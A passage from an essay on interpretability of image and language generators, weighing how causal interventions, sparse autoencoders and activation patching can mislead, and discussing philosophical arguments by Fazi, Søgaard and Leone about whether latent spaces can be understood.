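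Researchers choose the number of features before training an SAE, so it isn't a fixed property of the generator. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights can also learn different features. A share of features therefore applies only to the set that one SAE learned.

This makes the completeness claim harder to test than it appears. Reconstruction improves as dictionaries grow. When He and colleagues enlarged theirs from 8,192 features to 262,144, the average squared error fell to about one seventeenth of its earlier value. This steady improvement would count against the claim if coverage meant reconstruction. But the larger dictionary also had 32 times as many features to name and test, so the share that people understood could have fallen while reconstruction improved.

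In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of language model activations that a dictionary leaves out. They could predict about half of it from the original activation with a linear rule, so some of it has a simple structure that the features had missed.

A more direct measure would be to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which removes whatever the SAE failed to capture, and record how much the picture or text changes. Surkov and colleagues show such pictures for ten random prompts and one block of SDXL Turbo. Even if a picture didn't change, that would only show that all the SAE's features together, including those nobody has named, can replace the layer's activations. To measure coverage in the causal sense, researchers would have to repeat the test using only the features whose labels had held up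 under intervention.

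## When a successful intervention misleads

A label can hold up under intervention and still misdescribe what a network does. A microprocessor makes this easy to see because people already understand how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and recorded which games still started. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, while disabling 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a researcher could have wrongly labeled one of them "the Donkey Kong transistor".

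That name is wrong, even though the causal effect behind it is real. The chip's transistors form parts such as adders, which do the same job in any program. Only one game fails when it depends on an operation that the other two don't need, and testing other games would have suggested other names. Likewise, a unit whose ablation removes trees from a picture might produce a texture that trees need and the other objects tested do not. Bau and colleagues had additional evidence for their tree units, which were active where the trees were, but ablation alone could not have distinguished a unit for trees from a unit for such a texture.

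### A patch through an unused pathway

A patch can also produce exactly the predicted change by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden activations and combines them into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

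The input reaches the output only through h₃. The activation h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, while h₂ could change the output but is always zero.

If x is 1 in one run and 5 in another, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Copying h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. Patching along v adds the difference between the two runs in that direction, (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), to the first run's activations. They become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

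This patch transfers the whole answer without changing h₃, the only unit that normally carries it. The difference between the runs comes from h₁, and the patch changes the output through h₂, which it sets to a value that no input can produce.

Language models have room for many such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small reduces 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it changes the model's output as intended. The patches came from prompts with the two names in the opposite order and were meant to make the model choose the wrong name. A score of 100% means the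 patch removed all of the model's preference for the right name.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction cannot affect the output by itself, but removing it reduced the MLP direction's effect by about 70%, compared with less than 10% for the direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found similar MLP directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is not evidence of what the MLP has learned.

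They found the same pattern when they patched facts. They also showed that in several layers a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as intervening along one direction, and that this intervention depends on the direction's disconnected part. This may explain how Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

### Is the pathway an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a test that removes the disconnected part of a direction would also classify h₃ as an illusion, even though h₃ obviously carries the input in the small network. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2),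 and patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This result depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than 1, whereas a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling the remainder to length 1 would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example it removes the discrepancy. The activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. However, v then passes the test too, because the network has only one output and both directions leave a remainder that points the same way. This small network therefore cannot show whether the test separates real representations from false ones.

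Their broader argument, which doesn't depend on the example, is that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may well have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the coordinates of the small network would make v look like the genuine direction and h₃ like a mixture. For real models, they argue that explanations mixing the activations of attention heads and MLPs are less convincing because these components do different kinds of work.

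The two groups also read the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues treat changing 4.2% of answers as a null result. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three contributions as large as this one would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues have the stronger case in the experiments on facts, because each direction came from a single pair of facts and may not work for any other.

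Their measurements nevertheless agree. DAS changed 70% of GPT-2's answers when Wu and colleagues applied it to the residual stream and 4% when they applied it to the MLP. The disagreement is mainly about what an explanation is for. A dormant pathway is enough to control an output, but it does not explain how the network produces its usual outputs, which is what the translation claim is about.

### Activations outside the usual range

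In the small network, the patch worked by giving h₂ a value it never has in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) say in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often push activations out of their natural range. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, some will land outside any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

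Grant and colleagues also found that three methods moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution: adding an average difference, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and a version of DAS.

Pushing activations outside their usual range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, for instance because the next weight matrix maps it to zero. It becomes misleading when it activates a unit that is inactive in ordinary runs. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a network computes three units from four activations and outputs class A if the units sum to more than zero, and class B otherwise. The average difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a B activation should change the output to A.

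| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, example 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, example 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, example 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 1, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, example 2, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts succeed, but one works only through unit 3, which none of the four natural activations switches on. That shift is an average of natural differences, like the directions for glasses and smiles that Haas and colleagues computed. So a direction derived from ordinary runs is less likely to work through an artificial route, but it still can.

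Grant and colleagues propose a safeguard, which is to move each shifted activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in both cases, halfway between two A activations. Unit 3 becomes inactive, but the total is now 0, so the network doesn't answer A and neither shift succeeds. The safeguard has also cancelled the success that came through unit 1, which natural A activations do use.

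Shifted activations can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the shift gives the intended answer in some contexts, but in others it gives an unrelated third answer that the unshifted network would not have given. Testing an edit on a few prompts could easily miss this.

Another remedy is to penalise DAS for straying from natural activations that have the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance from those activations without lowering accuracy. On an artificial task, Grant and colleagues found that interventions that strayed further tended to be less accurate on new classes. They stress that staying close reduces the risk of a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

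### Layers that compensate

Ablation can mislead in the opposite way, by making an important component look unimportant. Another unit may already be doing the same job, as in the invented park generator, or a later layer may increase its contribution only after an earlier layer is removed.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. They also measured its total effect, which is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt everything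 that depends on it.

Suppose a layer adds 3 points to the score of "Paris". If we ablate it, a later attention layer adds 2.5 points instead of 1, and an MLP that normally subtracts 1 point subtracts only 0.5. The score falls by 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point, which is only a third of the layer's direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues saw both kinds of change. When they ablated the attention in layer 18, for example, the attention in layer 20 contributed more, and several MLPs that had been lowering the score did so less.

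Dropout can't explain this compensation, because the model was trained without it. Dropout switches off random units during training, which makes a network less sensitive to losing them. Later work, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), also found compensation in attention layers.

Something similar happens when nothing is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the contribution of the one before. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. For random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine of even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero.

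The pattern is absent early in training and develops later. Patrawala and colleagues also found through interventions that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. A steering vector might therefore lose some of its effect in the next layer, which could help explain why steering often needs extreme strengths. GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, so conclusions from the many patching studies on GPT-2 may not apply to models that do.

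### Many circuits in one small network

Even if an intervention avoids all these problems, another explanation might pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

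They removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that still got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The circuits had 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 each. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and swapped activations between runs to find units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

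Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in a connection that has little effect, so the number of substantially different explanations is probably lower. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

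Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out and show that they make no causal difference. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions, and several circuits may likewise be equally useful for prediction and control. But anyone who wants to know which steps the network takes still has to choose among them.

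### Maps that fit any algorithm

The search is even less restrictive when researchers may transform the activations before interpreting them. They apply an invertible function φ to a layer's activations and let some of the resulting numbers stand for a variable in an algorithm. Then they replace those numbers with their values from another run and use φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. In DAS, φ is usually a rotation, which is a linear map.

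Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, some φ makes any algorithm for a task match any network that solves it, with perfect accuracy. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
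- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be assigned to the layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these are plausible for language models. Since every input produces distinct activations, φ can work like a lookup table that converts each swap into activations that produce the required output. The algorithm is then contained in φ, so we learn nothing about the network from the match.

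The experiments went further than the theorem, because they also succeeded with networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues studied the same name-completion task with Pythia language models. In the 410-million-parameter model, a flexible φ reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even when the weights were still random, although the model itself began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of a linear φ followed the model's own accuracy more closely but sometimes exceeded it.

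Restricting φ therefore makes the test somewhat informative again, but it assumes something about how networks store information, and some concepts may be stored non-linearly. Testing on new material is a more neutral safeguard. The flexible φ failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

This result does not undermine most of the experiments on generators, which copy activations directly or add a single direction. It casts more doubt on the edits by Kwon and colleagues, who trained a small network to compute a separate shift for each picture. But a single averaged shift worked almost as well, so the edits cannot have depended much on tailoring the shift to each picture.

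### When concepts are identifiable

With enough restrictions, uniqueness can be proved instead of merely hoped for. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, give conditions under which the concepts that a generative model learns must match those that produced the data. Each learned concept Ẑ_i then depends on exactly one true concept,

Ẑ_i = h_i(Z_π(i)),

where π allows for a different order and h_i is an invertible function. A learned "smile" might use a different scale from the true one, but it could not be mixed with age.

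The theorem treats a picture as the last of several levels, which run from text through abstract concepts to finer details. A concept such as "bicycle" depends on a coherent arrangement of parts such as wheels, a frame and handlebars. The main conditions are these:

- The picture contains enough information to recover the concepts at every level.
- The probabilities that connect neighbouring levels vary smoothly.
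- Changes in a higher-level concept affect its parts in sufficiently different ways.
- For every part, there is a group of higher-level concepts that have only that part in common.

The last condition is a form of causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. For example, if cars and bicycles share wheels and nothing else, comparing them isolates "wheel", but if knights and horses always appear together, a model will learn them as one concept. The learned model must also generate exactly the same distribution of pictures as the true process, and its concepts must not have more parts than the true ones.

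Kong and colleagues applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-schnell. They trained sparse autoencoders at an early, a middle and a late denoising step, then used a causal discovery algorithm to connect the features into a graph. Steering a high-level feature changed a cat's whole face, while steering a lower-level one changed only its eyes. When they switched off the most active feature on 10,000 prompts, the perceived change (LPIPS) averaged 0.220 at the early step, 0.020 at the middle step and 0.002 at the late one. This decline fits a hierarchy of concepts, but it would be likely even without a hierarchy, because an early change has more denoising steps in which to spread.

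The features were useful for control. On one set of prompts designed to get around safeguards, suppressing the relevant features reduced the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity from 98.70% to 0.66%. The method had the best score on two of the four benchmarks for this task.

We don't know whether real generators meet the theorem's conditions. Nobody has a list of the true concepts behind photographs to check the learned ones against, and a trained generator only approximates the distribution of its data. The autoencoders also limit how many features are active at once, not how many parts each concept has, as the theorem requires. Kong and colleagues found that the graph was too dense to interpret with a loose limit and too sparse to explain the picture with a strict one, so its content partly depends on a setting they chose. The theorem shows that unique concepts are possible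 in principle, but the experiments do not establish that these models have them.

### Controls that make the evidence stronger

Each of these problems suggests a control:

| Control | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Change random units, or push equally far in a random direction | Any change of that size has the effect |
| Repeat the procedure on a network with random weights | The method creates the match by itself |
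| Test on examples with content that played no part in the search | The direction or map fits only its training examples |
| Patch the whole component, and patch the direction without its disconnected part | The effect uses a dormant pathway |
| Compare altered activations with natural ones, in several contexts | The effect needs a state the model never reaches |
| Measure direct effects, and ablate possible backups together | A component only looks unimportant |
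| Test rival labels and circuits in the same way | Another explanation fits equally well |

Bau and colleagues switched off random units as a control, and Haas and colleagues added random directions. These are among the easiest controls for an intervention to pass. A test on new content is harder to pass, and it matters most when an optimiser chose the intervention for its effect.

A precise prediction is an even more demanding test. Chen and colleagues moved objects towards chosen places in the picture, although their intervention could have worked through a dormant pathway. Checking the size of an effect also helps. In Huang and Chang's counting experiment, copied tokens changed the answer, but even three tokens from an image with four objects never raised it from 1 to 4.

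## Whether causal control answers the philosophical argument

Even with every control, an intervention shows only that changing certain activations changes the output in a way people can name. Fazi (2021) gives the most developed argument for doubting that this amounts to knowing what the activations represent. The argument concerns how people could come to share a machine's abstractions, so better instruments alone would not answer it.

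### Fazi's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Deep networks form their own abstractions, which nobody designed.
- One party can convey an abstraction to another only if they have some experience in common.
- Humans and computing machines have no experience in common.
- Therefore no common standard exists for measuring their abstractions against each other, which makes the two incommensurable.

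Fazi illustrates the premise about abstractions with handwritten digits. A person may see a zero as an upright oval, but a network trained on thousands of scanned zeros detects complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels. Fazi holds that no person could have abstracted these patterns. The argument's conclusion leads Fazi to warn that researchers who try to explain AI by translating its workings into human terms may find nothing to translate.

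Fazi describes the models as inexpressible only "at present", which is hard to reconcile with the premise that they are inexpressible because people and machines have no experience in common. Better techniques would not create common experience, so if that premise is right, the models should stay inexpressible. If they could become expressible, something else must be the obstacle now.

Fazi also accepts that people can compare human and machine abstractions, though never completely. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who in 1962 called successive scientific theories incommensurable, likewise denied that this made comparison impossible. The term comes from Greek mathematics. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Their ratio is √2, or about 1.41421, and no fraction equals it. Even without a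 common unit, we can see that the diagonal is longer, and fractions can approximate the ratio as closely as we like. For example, 7/5 is 1.4 and 99/70 is about 1.41429.

Fazi's examples are digit recognition and DeepMind's Go programs, which don't generate images or text. One of the Go programs, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Fazi calls its autonomy "doubled" because both its training inputs and its outputs were somewhat independent of human knowledge. Image and text generators learn from photographs, captions and prose that people made, so their training inputs lack that independence.

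### Testing the premises

The experiments support the premise that networks form their own abstractions. Nobody designed the directions that Zhang and colleagues found for celebrity faces, and people could not interpret most of those directions. But Fazi also says that the way a network organises information is "entirely and exclusively computational", and the evidence supports this claim less well. Bau and colleagues could remove trees from a GAN's pictures without removing the buildings, so that network separates trees from buildings at least roughly where people do.

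The premise that conveying an abstraction requires common experience may hold for conversation, but experimenters don't learn about a network by conversing with it. Biologists cannot see ultraviolet light, yet they have learned which ultraviolet patterns on flowers attract bees by changing the patterns and observing the bees. Researchers study generators in much the same way. The premise would show that latent space cannot be known only if it also applied to learning by experiment, and the interventions count against that broader version.

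No intervention tests whether people and machines have experience in common, and Fazi's critics don't need to claim that they do. A generator trained on captioned photographs has learned from material that people had already divided into categories such as trees, doors and faces. This could explain why some of its abstractions overlap with human ones even if it experiences nothing.

### A world inside the model

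Fazi's later work focuses more on what language models build than on what people cannot express. Fazi's *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024) uses *synthetic* in its older sense of putting things together, rather than the usual sense of artificial. On this account, a language model combines its many scattered representations into a stable, if imperfect, whole. The model has no access to the things its words refer to, but its encodings of words and the relations among them form what Fazi's *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* calls "not the world as such but a world".

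In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson doubts that the idea of a separate machine world makes sense. The objection comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1974 that nobody could identify a wholly untranslatable language, because recognising something as language already means understanding part of it. Denson therefore concludes that a model's words are about the same world as ours. For example, people who call a language model's false statement a hallucination assume that the statement was about the world they live in.

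Fazi replies that the error exists only for human readers, while the model has simply continued the text with probable tokens. People and machines share these tokens but not necessarily their meanings. Fazi likewise says that glitches, the visible faults in digital images, exist "in the eye of the beholder".

Bau and colleagues' repair of faulty GAN pictures complicates this reply. People set the standard for what counted as a fault, but the units identified by that standard did cause the faults. A distinction made by human viewers can therefore correspond to a causal difference inside a generator. Fazi and Denson could both accept this result, so it does not decide whether a model refers to the outside world.

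Fazi also points out that distributed representations do not match cultural concepts one to one. The experiments largely support this. In one layer of a GAN that generates living rooms, 65 units matched sofas. But a concept can still correspond to a group of units, which researchers can list and test together.

In defending Kuhn against Davidson, Fazi notes that Kuhn later described incommensurability as local, affecting groups of related terms rather than whole languages. Experiments can test a local version, because some groups of concepts may translate well and others badly. For example, the position of an object in a picture has translated fairly well, while several character traits in language models have not. But a local version does not support a general claim about latent space, and Fazi's stated aim in 2021 was a more radical concept than Kuhn's.

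### A working translation

The best reason to treat interventions as an answer is that some of them work as translations. Someone who knew only the word "glasses" could use the corrected direction that Haas and colleagues computed for it to get roughly the intended result, which is what people expect of a dictionary.

Fazi adopts Kuhn's distinction between translating a term, which requires an equivalent in the other language, and interpreting it, which only requires making it intelligible. Many of the labels that have held up under intervention are interpretations rather than translations. For example, the "door" units in the church GAN add a door to a wall but nothing to the sky. No English word means exactly that, but an English sentence can explain it.

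Anyone who argues from incommensurability that latent space cannot be known faces a dilemma. If incommensurability rules out only exact equivalents, it probably applies to most units in a generator, but people can still learn what those units do. If it also rules out interpretation, the door units are a counterexample.

Even a translation that works may not provide understanding. Fazi cites the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 distinction between researchers who want to explain how inputs lead to outputs and those who only want accurate predictions. Control is a third aim, and people can achieve it without explaining anything, as they do when they write a prompt. A steering direction might also work through a pathway that the network never otherwise uses.

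Levin sets a lower standard for knowledge. Someone knows something in an embedding space (a space in which a model represents meanings as vectors) if they can locate it and move towards it, even if they can't describe it. Levin calls this navigational knowledge. By this standard, someone who can reliably add a smile already knows something about the space. This is reasonable, but such knowledge can be very limited, just as a driver who knows which pedal stops the car may know nothing about brakes.

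Understanding should also allow people to predict the results of cases they have not tried. Bau and colleagues learned where doors can appear only by trial and could not explain the rule, so they had described the units' effect well but had only begun to explain it.

### Who supplies the words

Critics can object that the researchers supplied the human concepts themselves. Bau and colleagues relied on a segmentation network's list, Kwon and colleagues on CLIP, and Haas and colleagues on a classifier's attributes. Such methods seem able to find only features that already have names.

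The objection has two parts. The first is that researchers overlook whatever they have no word for. This is true of any search that begins with a list, and it limits what the search can find. The second is that the match between word and activation is an artefact of the vocabulary, which is a serious problem for methods that measure without intervening. Boisnard placed 301 artworks along axes between opposed phrases, but any two phrases with different encodings, even "Tuesday" and "Thursday", define an axis on which every artwork has a position.

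Interventions are less vulnerable to this argument, because the experimenter chooses the word but can't choose whether the picture changes. Mansi and colleagues switched off all 14 neurons they had found for dogs, and the model still drew dogs, so the choice of vocabulary does not guarantee success. Interventions are more vulnerable when an optimiser searches thousands of numbers for any change that satisfies the label, as in the work of Kwon and colleagues.

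The labelling models may also encode a phrase differently from how their users understand it. Boisnard found that OpenAI's CLIP placed 59.7% of the works towards the body end of an axis from "building-landscape" to "human body-face", while OpenCLIP placed 52.1% there and SigLIP only 6.9%. Part of the gap may come from where zero falls on each model's axis. But the works that SigLIP placed towards the body end were academic or naturalistic nudes, which suggests that its encoding of "human body-face" favours a particular kind of body.

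A high score in an experiment that relies on SigLIP, such as Xu and colleagues', therefore shows a match only with SigLIP's version of a phrase. Boisnard similarly distinguishes the mathematical latent space, which contains only vectors and angles, from the semantic one, which is an interpretation of that geometry.

### Found first and named afterwards

Defenders of the experiments can reply that researchers find principal components and sparse autoencoder features without using labels, and name them afterwards. The objection that researchers can find only what already has a name is therefore false as stated.

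The reply has limits, because researchers still decide which layer to use, how many directions to look for and what the method should reward, such as high variance or sparsity. They also tend to report the directions they can name. Zhang and colleagues are unusual in giving the share that people could not interpret. An edit also cannot confirm a name that was chosen by looking at it. Surkov and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing each feature's caption before they tested it.

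Some researchers have also returned to using words to make the features useful. Xu and colleagues searched for features by phrase, while He and colleagues used CLIP to link features to chosen concepts. The features still count as discovered, but these methods again favour those that have a name.

Geometry suggests that names will always be in short supply. Levin points out that the number N of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n:

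N ~ eᶜⁿ,

where c is a positive constant that depends on how much overlap still counts as nearly perpendicular. Levin writes that a space of 768 dimensions has more such directions than the universe has atoms, which is true only if the standard is loose. A stricter calculation uses the fact that two random directions have a cosine larger than ε, in either direction, with a probability of at most 2e^(−nε²/2). For n = 768 and ε = 0.3, that is about 2 in 10¹⁵. About 30 million directions can therefore fit with every pair at least 72 degrees apart, which is still far more than the number of words in any language.

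A generator with room for 30 million directions need not use them, and most random directions have little effect. Human concepts can also take several words to express, as the GAN unit for white bars shows, and people can point to an effect and coin a term for it. An unnamed direction is strong evidence for the translation claim only if people still cannot describe its effect after studying it.

### Which space is "the" latent space?

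Schaerf builds on Fazi's idea of synthesis to distinguish two kinds of generator. A generator performs synthesis in a strict sense when one compact space determines almost the whole output, as the bottleneck does in a GAN. It performs synthesis in a broad sense when only all the layers together contain the complete information. Schaerf concludes from layer swaps that diffusion models are of this second kind.

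In a model such as Stable Diffusion, "the latent space" can mean the starting noise, the encoded prompt, the h-space or a compressed version of the picture. The compressed version is a grid of, for instance, 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, which a decoder expands into the finished image. Schaerf compares this decoding to decompressing a JPEG file and finds that the grid is not dense, smooth or organised in the way people expect of a latent space.

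A general claim that the latent space of such a model can or cannot be known therefore needs to specify which space. Swapping the h-space tests one candidate and provides little evidence about the compressed picture. Somaini's definition, which assumes a single space, fits a GAN much better than a diffusion model. Schaerf warns that such metaphors may become "folk theories" once the technology they described has changed.

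Schaerf also uses the layer swaps to argue against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models converge on similar representations because they all learn the structure of reality. If true, the hypothesis might provide something like the common standard that Fazi says is missing. The structure and content layers are in different positions in different models, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because two models could represent the same similarities between pictures at different depths.

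### Opacity from size

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, looks for a more ordinary source of opacity than alien abstractions. Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to a certain output, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its training data produced its weights.

Søgaard looks for the causes of each kind of opacity by taking simple models that people can follow and imagining them with one property of neural networks added at a time. One such model is a decision tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in another. Nobody could follow a tree with a million nested questions, even if each were as plain as "Is it red?", so Søgaard concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity. Making the tree non-linear or letting it use continuous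 numbers does not by itself make it opaque. Søgaard also concludes that training on small batches whose order affects the result is enough to cause training-opacity.

If this is right, a network could be opaque even if every unit had a perfect human label, because there would still be too many units for people to keep track of. This supports the completeness claim more than the translation claim.

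Søgaard also rejects the view that networks are opaque because their hidden units have no inherent meaning. A hidden unit may simply combine several inputs, much as mass combines volume and density. Fazi could object that people understand mass because volume and density already have names, and that the decision tree likewise starts from named properties such as colour. The individual pixels that an image network receives have no comparable meaning. Søgaard answers that more complicated combinations are hard to understand because of their size, but admits having no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

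On this view, explaining a network is like summarising a long book. If f is the network and g a simpler account of it, the task is to minimise

D(f, g) + λ|g|,

where D measures how far the account departs from the network, |g| is the length of the account and λ sets how much brevity matters. A list of 20 tree units is short but leaves almost half of the tree pixels unaccounted for. A printout of every weight leaves nothing out but is as long as the network. Removing 19 out of every 20 weights from a network with a million would still leave 50,000, too many for anyone to follow.

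In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge drew a related distinction between how-opacity, which concerns the way a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Boge considers what-opacity unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts that their opacity is unique, since other large models are also hard to follow.

Interventions on a trained generator can reduce what-opacity and inference-opacity, because they show what some of its parts do. They cannot show how training produced those parts, so researchers may know that certain units draw trees without knowing why the network came to have those units. Søgaard estimates that a full account of training would have to summarise at least m × n² interactions, where m is the number of data batches and n is the number of weights. With a million of each, that is 10¹⁸ interactions.

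### Reading generated images as signs

In *The Semiotics of Latency*, Leone (2024) approaches generated images and text through semiotics, the study of signs and how they produce meaning. Leone calls latent space "structurally unknowable" and states that nobody can trace artificial meaning causally to the system that produced it. Fazi and Somaini do not make this strong claim. Leone concludes that we can explore the space only through semiotics, by studying the meanings of its outputs.

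The interventions show that the causal part of this claim is wrong. Lincroft and colleagues changed a language model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris" by copying one vector, so that vector is a cause of the changed answer. Leone's wording is also less absolute in places. Leone writes that no microscope can show how ChatGPT produces its sentences, "or it would be too expensive to make one anyway", which allows that the obstacle may only be expense. Leone adds that companies choose to present their systems as impenetrable for commercial reasons, and publishing the models would remove that part of the obstacle.

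The problem that Schaerf describes also applies to Leone's definition of latent space. Leone defines it as the space of variational autoencoders, which Leone calls the basis of current generative AI. In Stable Diffusion, that space holds the compressed picture, which exists only after most of the denoising is done. Text generators like ChatGPT do not depend on such a space.

Leone's proposed method, subtle reading, does not depend on the claim about causes. It falls between close reading, which examines a single text in detail, and distant reading, which applies statistics to a very large number of texts. Its practitioners look for faint patterns in what a system produces and study how those patterns create meaning for the people who encounter them. Interventions do not address how this meaning arises. They can show which activations put glasses on a face, but not whether viewers take the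 glasses as a sign of age, learning or fashion.

Semiotic interpretation can also suggest what to test. Haas and colleagues' direction for glasses also changed age and gender before they corrected it. An engineer may treat this as a side effect to remove, while a semiotician may see an association in the training photographs that needs interpreting.

Levin also draws on the semiotics of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, calling a vector's meaning indexical because it depends on the vector's position relative to other vectors, not on convention. But Peirce's index has a real connection with its object, as smoke has with fire, and a vector's position alone does not establish one. Interventions can test for such a connection by showing whether changing the vector changes what appears in the picture.

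These interventions can also provide material for an older semiotic method, the commutation test, in which an analyst replaces one element of a text or picture and asks whether its meaning changes. With the same noise and prompt, a generator can produce two portraits that differ mainly in the glasses, and viewers can say how their reading of the person differs. The uncorrected glasses direction that Haas and colleagues found would spoil this test because it also changes the person's age, and viewers might be responding to that.
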